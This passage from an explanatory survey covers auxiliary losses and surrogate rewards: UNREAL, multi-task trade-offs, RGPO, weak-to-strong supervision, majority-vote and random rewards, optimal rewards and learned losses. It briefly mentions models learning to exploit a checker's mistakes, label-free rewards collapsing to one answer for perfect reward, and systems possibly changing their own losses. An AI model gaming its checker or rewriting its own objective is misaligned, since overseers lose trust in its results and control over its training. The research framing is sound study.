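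Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more obvious auxiliary task, reconstructing the screen image. On three maze levels, with settings tuned separately for each method, reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. They hypothesise that rewarding objects are rarely visible, so reconstruction trains the network mostly to represent irrelevant walls and floors.

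The UNREAL agent is outdated, but researchers still use its method. *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) added self-supervised losses to a navigation agent, including one that trained it to infer which actions led from one view to another. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an optional loss that trains a network to predict its own future features, and recommends this loss for sparse rewards and small batches.

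### When the extra task helps

Later experiments mostly agree that an auxiliary task helps when a system fails to learn something the main task requires from the main loss alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this in environments with a hidden state that the agent must track to earn reward. One auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict the true state. This is about as helpful as an auxiliary loss can be, but it wouldn't be available in practice. It added almost nothing on simple problems, because PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, already learned the state from reward. It helped on complex problems, and when a weaker algorithm replaced PPO.

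A loss for predicting the current symbol, which needs no privileged information, did not help on two of the simpler problems and sometimes lowered the reward. On a harder problem, the researchers gave the agent an extra observation that revealed a little of the state, and a loss for predicting it. Average reward over five runs was 0.93 with both and 0.90 with the observation alone. The loss made a larger difference outside the training conditions, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although the runs varied a lot.

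Image reconstruction has had similarly mixed results since UNREAL. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), it sometimes kept the agent from learning at all when the images contained moving distractors, but it could prevent collapse when rewards were sparse and the agent had to explore. Losses for predicting rewards and the next state improved control in one set of simulated tasks without distractors but did little on another benchmark.

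An auxiliary task can also fail to address the main problem. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) added a loss for predicting the next observation when training agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The loss made performance slightly more stable in familiar settings, but the agents still did badly in new layouts.

Auxiliary tasks that need their own experience also leave less for the main task. *Reinforcement Learning via Auxiliary Task Distillation* (2024) trained a simulated robot to move objects, some of them in a fridge, alongside simpler tasks such as picking things up. The robot never succeeded at the main task without the picking task. But training it to open the fridge, the easiest auxiliary task, mainly took experience away from the main one.

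### When the extra task hurts

It is hard to predict which auxiliary tasks will help, even with a good theory of why they should. Liebel and Körner trained a network on about 250,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Its main tasks were to segment cars and pedestrians and to estimate depth. They added time of day as an auxiliary task because changes in lighting make depth estimation harder, and weather because rain and snow make segmentation harder.

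| Tasks trained together | Segmentation accuracy (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 74.28% | – |
| Depth only | – | 0.0826 |
| Both | 72.83% | 0.0671 |
| Both, with time of day | 71.85% | 0.1132 |
| Both, with weather | 65.58% | 0.0570 |
| Both, with time of day and weather | 70.42% | 0.1793 |

Liebel and Körner's results were almost the reverse of what they intended. Adding the time-of-day task made depth estimation much worse, while adding the weather task improved depth estimation but lowered the segmentation score by more than seven points. They conclude that auxiliary tasks can boost performance, which is true of depth estimation with the weather task. But segmentation did best when trained alone, and with a quarter of a million labelled images, it was hardly short of data.

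The main tasks also affected each other. Adding segmentation improved depth estimation, but adding depth estimation made segmentation slightly worse. Shamsian and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Standley and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. So even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one dataset and network to another. One possible cause is that the gradients of two losses can pull the shared parameters in opposite directions.

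*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) found both help and harm from auxiliary losses within a single robot task. The system predicts how each possible sequence of actions would change its internal features, then chooses the sequence that ends closest to the features of a goal image. In the stacking task, the robot succeeds if its hand is within 2 cm of the goal position and the object is within 4 cm. But in the main model, hand positions read from the features were typically off by 3.2 cm, so the features were too imprecise to distinguish success from failure reliably.

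They therefore added a loss that penalised errors in reading the relevant positions from the features, using a small output that they discarded after training. When the extra target was the hand's position, the reading error fell to 0.14 cm. However, the loss doesn't guarantee better plans, because it doesn't control how much each position affects the distance that the planner uses.

In a second system, which kept a pretrained image encoder fixed, the baseline succeeded in 32.0% of 1,000 stacking trials. Training the network to predict the hand's position as well raised this by 7.1 percentage points. Training it to predict the object's position instead lowered success by 7.7 points, even though the robot also needs to locate the object accurately. Training it to predict both raised success by 4.2 points. A plausible explanation is that the network became better at predicting the object's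 position but worse at predicting the hand's. All three differences from the baseline are statistically significant across trials, but Hara and Suzuki trained each model only once, so chance variation in training could account for some of them.

### Adding supervision where reward is sparse

Language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems also run short of training signal. A program checks each final answer and, in the simplest case, gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better-than-average ones more probable. If all the answers are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of four answers will all be wrong 96% of the time.

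Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, address this with an auxiliary loss. Their method, RGPO, normally requires a written solution to each training problem, and works as follows:

1. The model answers each problem several times without help. The reinforcement-learning loss uses only these answers.
2. If they are all wrong, the next pass through the data reveals one more piece of the written solution. If any is right, the next pass hides a piece. The first pass reveals nothing.
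3. Where some of the solution is visible, the model tries again, with that part, its earlier answer and the checker's feedback in the prompt.
4. RGPO keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unguided answer to the same problem.
5. The auxiliary loss raises the probability of each answer it kept.

The combined loss is

L = L_RL + λ L_SFT, with L_SFT = −E[ log π(ỹ | x) ]

where ỹ is a guided answer that RGPO kept and x is the original problem without the hint. Leaving out the hint matters, because nobody will supply one when the model is in use.

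With right-or-wrong rewards, the auxiliary loss disappears for any problem that the model solves at least once unaided. Step 4 therefore has a similar effect, problem by problem, to the estimation example, where the best weight fell as data accumulated. Phan and colleagues also derive that hints tend to shrink once the success rate exceeds a threshold, about 16% when the model makes four attempts.

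Replacing some unguided answers with guided ones raises the chance of at least one correct answer exactly when a guided answer is more likely to be correct than an unguided one. If a guided answer has a 20% chance of being correct and an unguided one has a 1% chance, four of each include at least one correct answer 61% of the time, compared with 8% for eight unguided answers.

Phan and colleagues first tested RGPO in a simulation in which each hard problem requires four difficult decisions with 16 options each. They deliberately made the written solutions wrong for three of the eight types of difficult decision. The table gives accuracy on new problems, without hints.

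| Training method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO plus a loss on copying the written solution | 99.7% | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping every guided answer | 99.5% | 12.8% |
| RGPO, always showing the full solution | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Copying the solutions taught the model their mistakes, and so did keeping every guided answer. Always showing the full solution was much worse. Because the solution included the final answer, the model learned to give answers without working through the decisions. It solved 71.2% of the hard training problems but only 1% of new ones, the same as guessing, and it stopped solving the easy problems that GRPO alone had mastered. RGPO kept only 7.4 guided answers per run on average, which was enough because the same difficult decisions recur across problems.

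The gains on a real language model were smaller. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and averaged its scores over four maths tests. The original model scored 16.1, compared with 19.7 after GRPO and 26.8 after RGPO. The best earlier method they tested reached 21.8. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the original model and GRPO both scored 28.3, and RGPO scored 32.2. The paper gives one figure per method with no measure of variation, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

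Another method, CHORD, adds a loss for directly imitating expert solutions. It raised the maths average to 21.1, above GRPO's, but lowered the average on the other tests to 25.8, below the original model's. RGPO trains on the model's own answers, which may be why it avoided this drop.

RGPO still relies on its checker. If a guided answer reaches the right number through bad reasoning, it passes step 4, and the auxiliary loss then trains the model to repeat it. Phan and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the risk that the model learns to exploit the checker's mistakes.

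## Learning from weak labels and from the model's own answers

The company with four hundred ratings could also get more labels by accepting worse ones. A weak label is a cheap, noisy or indirect signal used in place of a trusted label. The company could train a small reward model on its ratings and use it to judge a million more pairs of answers, or it could treat the assistant's own most common answer to a question as the correct one. In both cases, some of the labels used in the main loss would be wrong, and the company would be hoping for a trained model that is better than its labels.

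### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a model. In self-training, the model's most probable class for each unlabelled example becomes the label, and training continues as if that label were correct. Entropy minimisation skips the label and adds a loss on uncertainty itself:

entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes and a model that favours one of them at 60%, the pseudo-label loss is 0.51 and the entropy is 0.67. At 90%, they are 0.11 and 0.33. Both losses fall as the model becomes more confident in whatever it already favours.

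Lowering the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples can teach it something only if those examples have a helpful structure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) describes the usual assumption that similar examples are likely to have the same label. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) mentions another assumption, that the classes are well separated. If both hold, the examples form clusters with sparse space between them. A decision boundary that cuts through a cluster leaves many examples with predicted probabilities near 50%, where entropy is highest, so lowering the entropy moves the boundary into the space between clusters. A few trusted labels are then enough to identify the class of each cluster.

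But the clumps may not match the classes. The company's answers might clump by length rather than quality, and the same loss would then train the model to separate long answers from short ones.

Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of 60%, training on that label can raise the probability to 70%, and the model then assigns the same wrong label in the next round. Because the update changes features shared with similar examples, the model may also start to mislabel some that it previously got right.

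### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined weak labels with a model's own answers. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels for half of the data.
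2. They used its predictions on the other half as weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

A student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake in them. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a loss that favours the student's own answers:

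L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_weak) + α · CE(f, f_hardened)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", f_weak is the supervisor's, and f_hardened is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f) for a target q, which is lowest when f = q. Since it is linear in q, the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) · f_weak + α · f_hardened

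Suppose the weak label is 0.2 and the student gives 0.8, which hardens to 1. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so the student still answers "yes" after moving to the target, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it down to 0.2 and reverse its answer. With α = 0.75, which Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is exactly 0.8, so the student doesn't move.

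None of this depends on whether "yes" is correct, because the loss uses only the supervisor's and the student's predictions, not the correct label. In a two-class task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so letting the student keep its answer improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of those cases. That accuracy has to come from what the student learned in pretraining, because the loss doesn't guarantee it.

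Two details of the method affect whether the target follows the weak label or the student when they disagree. First, α starts at 0 and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate early on. With a weak label of 0.2, the target favours the student's "yes" only once α exceeds 0.375. Second, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples round to 1. If more than half of a batch scored above 0.8, the student's 0.8 would round to 0 and the target would be 0.1. This rule relies on knowing that the two classes are equally common. It usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

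### What the confidence loss achieved

Burns and colleagues tested students from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, as well as chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

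If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5, or 50%.

Students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task most like the company's own, where students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

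On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, presumably because they had less knowledge of their own to preserve. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of their tuning, so the improvement to nearly 80% isn't just the result of repeated adjustment.

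The confidence loss also appeared to work by the intended mechanism. It reduced agreement between student and supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong, and it reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised the PGR by 15 percentage points for plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

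Even without an added loss term, the student did not learn exactly what its loss rewarded. A student that fully minimised the plain loss would imitate the weak model perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Plain fine-tuning gave a positive PGR because training stopped short of that minimum and because large models were poor at copying the mistakes of small ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, since future models will have been trained much more on predicting what people say, including their mistakes. They also point out that the pretraining text probably contained material similar to many of the test questions, which makes the right answers easier to bring out.

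The confidence loss did not suit every task. Burns and colleagues say that its balanced threshold is practical only for tasks with few classes. For chess, their best method used a chain of intermediate-sized models as supervisors. For reward modelling, it was extra training on the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people preferred, and this raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. An ordinary entropy loss generally did less well than the confidence loss.

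### Later tests of the confidence loss

Later work has mostly found smaller gains. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B, a student with 14 billion parameters, on three of the same kinds of language task. The table shows accuracy in per cent; "selective" is their own method.

| Supervisor, dataset | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
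| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the confidence loss left the student worse than its GPT-2 supervisor, with a PGR of about −11%, but it helped when the supervisor was better. One possible reason is that the GPT-2 supervisor's poor labels led the student to wrong answers early in training, and the loss then reinforced those answers.

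The selective method first estimates the probability that the student can answer a question. If the estimate is above 80%, training uses the student's own label. Otherwise, it uses the weak label averaged with the labels of similar questions. To train the estimator, Lang and colleagues checked the student's answers against true labels from other datasets. The confidence loss doesn't use this information, which may be why the selective method did better in all six rows.

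Two papers with overlapping authors tested the confidence loss on preferences between answers. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "modest improvement" with GPT-2 models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve comparisons with plain cross-entropy, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. The confidence loss did better in seven of them, and its results ranged from 0.4 points worse to 1.7 points better. According to the same paper, the period over which α rises needs careful tuning. All of these students were far smaller than GPT-4, so the results don't contradict the 80% figure, but they suggest that it depends on a very wide gap and a very capable student.

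Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why confidence might help. They prove a bound of this form, averaged over data and training runs:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + student's entropy + ε

Lower entropy tightens the bound if nothing else changes. But ε grows with the student's distance from the truth, so a student that becomes confident in wrong answers lowers the entropy and raises ε.

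In both papers, the preferred change is instead to swap the roles of the two predictions in the cross-entropy. For a weak label of 0.2, the swapped loss is lowest when the student gives 0, not 0.2. This also makes the student more confident, but in the supervisor's answer. Yao and colleagues found that the swapped loss matched or beat the ordinary loss in 10 of 12 settings.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that training on weak labels has a more basic limit. They prove for a linear model that when the weak labels and the original model are both biased, compromising between them generally leaves an error, however much weakly labelled data there is. In the estimation example, by contrast, enough measurements made the guess unnecessary. Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the limit with a model that should learn to talk like a pirate. The weak supervisor, Falcon 7B, got the style right but named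 John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman. Fine-tuning on such answers teaches both the style and the mistakes. They propose instead putting a few weak answers in the prompt of the original, stronger model and using it to generate new labels. In their example, the new label kept the pirate style and correctly named Newman.

### Majority vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning can work without a supervisor. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on test questions without the correct answers. For each question, the model generates 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training uses 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for those whose final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest.

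Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set, but fell slightly on a test of graduate-level science, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Accuracy can rise without any new information. For example, on six of ten questions, a model might give the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer less often. On the other four, it might give the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is then 38%. With enough votes, the reward favours the 40% answer on every question. If training continues until the model always gives that answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it never gives the right answer to the other four questions. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1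 on all ten.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or another answer may get the most votes by chance, which is more likely when there are fewer votes. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and its closest rival 35%, the rival gets more votes than the right answer about 30% of the time with 64 sampled solutions, and about 3% of the time with 1,000. With enough samples, the vote almost always picks the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

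In the ten-question example, accuracy can't exceed that of the original majority answers. Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded that limit, in one case by more than 20 points, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others through shared parameters.

The paper's explanation for the gains on hard problems is less convincing. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Most of those correct rewards were zeros, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the label even when it was wrong too. But when the label is wrong, every solution that receives a 1 is wrong, and any correct solution receives a 0. GRPO therefore directly promotes only a wrong answer on that question.

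Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's solutions shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have reached it before giving an answer.

### How label-free rewards collapse

Longer training often undoes these gains. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority-vote labels, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. Label accuracy was already declining before the fall. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse. Identifying them requires the true answers, though, so removing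 them isn't a remedy.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how a collapse can spread across questions. A parameter that affects only one question receives a signal from that question's vote. A parameter that shifts every answer in the same direction, for example towards one particular number, receives a signal from all the votes and can therefore grow much faster. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question and earns a perfect reward. Blocking the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

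The model's own confidence can replace the vote as a reward, which is another form of entropy minimisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier work in which minimising entropy token by token improved reasoning without any labels, but warns that this can also lead the model to settle on inferior solutions with high confidence. A broader comparison, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), concludes that rewards based on a model's own outputs all amplify its existing preferences. These rewards help as long as the model's confident answers tend to be correct, but all of them eventually failed in the paper's experiments, whatever the settings.

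That paper calls collapse a fundamental limitation. The experiment with the shared direction suggests that at least its most extreme form can be avoided. But a stable version of the reward would still favour the wrong answer on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

Proposed remedies therefore tend to use evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with external tools, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't win automatically. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead monitors how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervenes based on these signs. This monitoring needs no labels, but a stable, dominant answer can still be wrong.

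### Random rewards

If a model improves after training on a surrogate, it is natural to conclude that the surrogate carried information about the target. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this doesn't follow. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several different rewards, and measured the change on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
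|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards, even though they contain no information about which answers are correct. Majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27.1 points, and without the random-reward result for comparison, a reader might attribute all of that gain to the vote.

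Random rewards can have a consistent effect even though they should push each answer up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the policy. Suppose the limit is 20% of a token's starting probability in either direction. Once the probability has risen by more than that, further upward pushes stop counting but downward ones still count, so on average the token moves back down. After a fall of more than 20%, the reverse happens. A token that starts at 90% can never rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 100%, so only the upward correction can apply to it. Both corrections can apply to a token that starts at 2%. Clipping can thus strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time. In Qwen2.5-Math this included reasoning in the style of code, which tends to go with correct answers.

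*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

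A third explanation is that a strong enough model can benefit from random rewards even if it has not memorised the answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports evidence that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the effect of clipping mainly to lower entropy. The baseline scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a baseline is too low because of the prompt or the answer format, training can appear to improve reasoning when it has only fixed the format.

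*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt can supply information that the reward lacks. The paper trained a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The instruction can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

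The studies use different models, prompts and clipping rules, so *Checking the Checkers* does not settle the cause. Whatever the cause, a random reward is a useful control for other surrogates. The gains from random rewards mostly did not carry over to Llama models, and largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. The 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B is therefore better evidence than the 37-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that majority votes carry information.

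Weak-to-strong experiments need a similar control, a comparison between the student and the same model before fine-tuning. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor, so a student that learned nothing from the weak labels could still score highly because of its pretraining. Burns and colleagues made this comparison for chess and found that some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning than before.

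## Why a capable system may be given, or may find, its own extra losses

So far, engineers have chosen each extra loss by hand, from UNREAL's pixel control to the confidence loss for weak labels. A more general argument suggests that capable systems will tend to end up with extra losses even if nobody sets out to design a particular one. It has four premises:

1. Trusted signals are scarce relative to what the system must learn.
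2. Other experience is cheap.
3. Some loss on that experience improves performance on the target.
4. A process that can change the loss and measure the result will find such a loss.

The first two are often true, as with the company's few ratings and plentiful unrated text. The other two premises need more support.

The process in the last premise could be a designer who tries out losses one at a time, an outer training loop (a program that trains a system, checks how well it does and adjusts the loss), or the system itself, changing the loss it learns from. The evidence is strongest for designers and weakest for systems that change their own losses.

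### A different reward for a limited agent

UNREAL's extra losses shaped the features it learned but did not change the reward its playing policy was trained to maximise. Changing that reward can also improve performance, even when performance is measured by the original reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life. The agent never receives this score. It learns from a reward r, and the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

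r* = argmax E[ F(h) ]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r. Finding r* became known as the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 dissertation.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it's thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 if it was also thirsty and by 0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent had too much to gain from drinking and didn't eat often enough.

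The penalty helped because the agent had only 75,000 steps. With unlimited time, it could have learned from food alone that water was worth fetching. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that, in general, a different reward helps by compensating for an agent's limits.

Their clearest example is a simulated bird that looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird changes rows on the left. There is always one worm, at the dead end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

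The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation and uses these counts to plan far ahead. But it has no memory of which corridors it has just checked. Sorg and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

R = β_E · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The designer's own reward has β_E = 1 and β_c = 0. The best reward they found has β_E = 0.147 and β_c = 0.989, so it gives far more weight to doing something the bird hasn't done lately than to eating. The table converts their results into worms per 200,000 steps, the length of each trial.

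| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Learns from the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. It takes 5 steps to get from the end of one corridor to the end of the next, 6 to get from the top to the bottom, and one more to eat. After eating at the top, the bird should check the middle and then, if necessary, the bottom. This takes 6 or 11 steps with equal probability, which averages 8.5. The average is the same starting from the bottom. Starting from the middle takes 6 or 12 steps, which averages 9. Across all three starting points, the bird needs an average of 8.67 steps per worm, which gives 0.1154 worms per step.

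The designer's own reward does much worse than moving at random, probably because the bird gets stuck. Once it has found a worm in one corridor, going back there is the only way it knows to get food, but no worm can appear there until the bird has eaten one somewhere else. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance of success without bringing it to zero, so the bird keeps going back. The average of 1.7 worms per trial fits this explanation.

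The best reward breaks the habit by favouring actions the bird has not taken recently. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.49, while repeating it after a hundred earns 0.98, so the bird moves on to neglected corridors, where the worms are. Someone who saw only this reward might conclude that the designer mainly wanted the bird to keep moving and cared only a little about worms.

Sorg and colleagues found similar gains for other limits. In a world with a dark room that the agent couldn't model properly, a reward that penalised poorly predicted situations raised the food eaten per step from 0.0138 to 0.0895. The most an agent could eat per step while avoiding the room was 0.0903. A rounded version of this reward also worked in another world, where a fan blew the agent away from its food. But these worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed most of them, along with the candidate rewards,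 to demonstrate the effect.

One of their results counts against the general argument. When they made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, replacing the designer's reward with a different one helped only at intermediate planning depths. An agent that didn't plan at all ignored any reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could always find its way to the worm, and the designer's reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents never need a different reward, so the benefit should shrink as agents become more capable.

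The case for a different reward depends on how capable the agent is relative to its task. Developers tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, and a system that can plan perfectly eight steps ahead is still very limited if its job takes months. The case therefore remains strong where tasks get harder at least as fast as systems become more capable, but it is weak for a very capable system on an easy task.

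### Searching for the loss automatically

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list, which had 54,000 candidates in a second experiment. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) describes a program that evolves reward functions instead. Later methods use two nested loops to search for whole losses.

OpenAI used this design in Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG), where the loss is itself a neural network:

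1. The program picks a task from a family, such as moving a robot's gripper to a certain position.
2. In the inner loop, a new agent learns the task from scratch by minimising the current loss.
3. The outer loop measures how much reward the trained agent earns.
4. It then adjusts the parameters of the loss so that future agents earn more.

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG), OpenAI evolved a loss for training simulated ants to walk to targets in the right half of an arena. The researchers then froze the loss and put a target in the left half, and new ants learned to walk left. Ants trained with RL², a method that learns a policy directly instead of a loss, kept walking right. But each EPG loss suits only one small family of tasks, and OpenAI thought a loss evolved for ants was unlikely to work for a game such as *Space Invaders*. DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a more recent learned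 update rule.

AuxiLearn, a method from Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, keeps the main loss and learns only the added part. It looks for

φ* = argmin L_A( W*(φ) ), where W*(φ) = argmin L_T(W, φ)

W stands for the network's parameters and φ for those of the added loss. L_T is the training objective, including the added loss. L_A is the main loss alone, on labelled examples that the inner loop doesn't use. To improve φ, the outer loop estimates how a small change in it would shift the trained network, and whether that shift would lower L_A. An exact calculation would take far too much computation, so AuxiLearn approximates it and alternates between updating W and φ.

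The earlier example of estimating a single number shows how this works, with λ in the role of φ. Suppose the training measurements average 12, the guess is 10, and some held-back measurements average 10.5. With λ = 0, the estimate is 12. Raising λ pulls the estimate towards 10, so the outer loop raises λ to 3, where the estimate is (12 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 10.5 and matches the held-back average. If the outer loop used only the training measurements to choose λ, it would always choose 0.

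AuxiLearn can also create an auxiliary task. A second network generates extra labels for the training images, the main network learns to predict them, and the outer loop adjusts the second network to improve performance on the main task. For images of deer, one group formed by these labels contained only animals with antlers. Navon and colleagues compared this method with training on the main task alone and with using labels from a fixed, untrained network. The table gives percentage accuracy after training with little labelled data and no pretraining.

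| Images | Main task only | Labels from an untrained network | AuxiLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (more classes) | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Birds | 37.2 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 26.1 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
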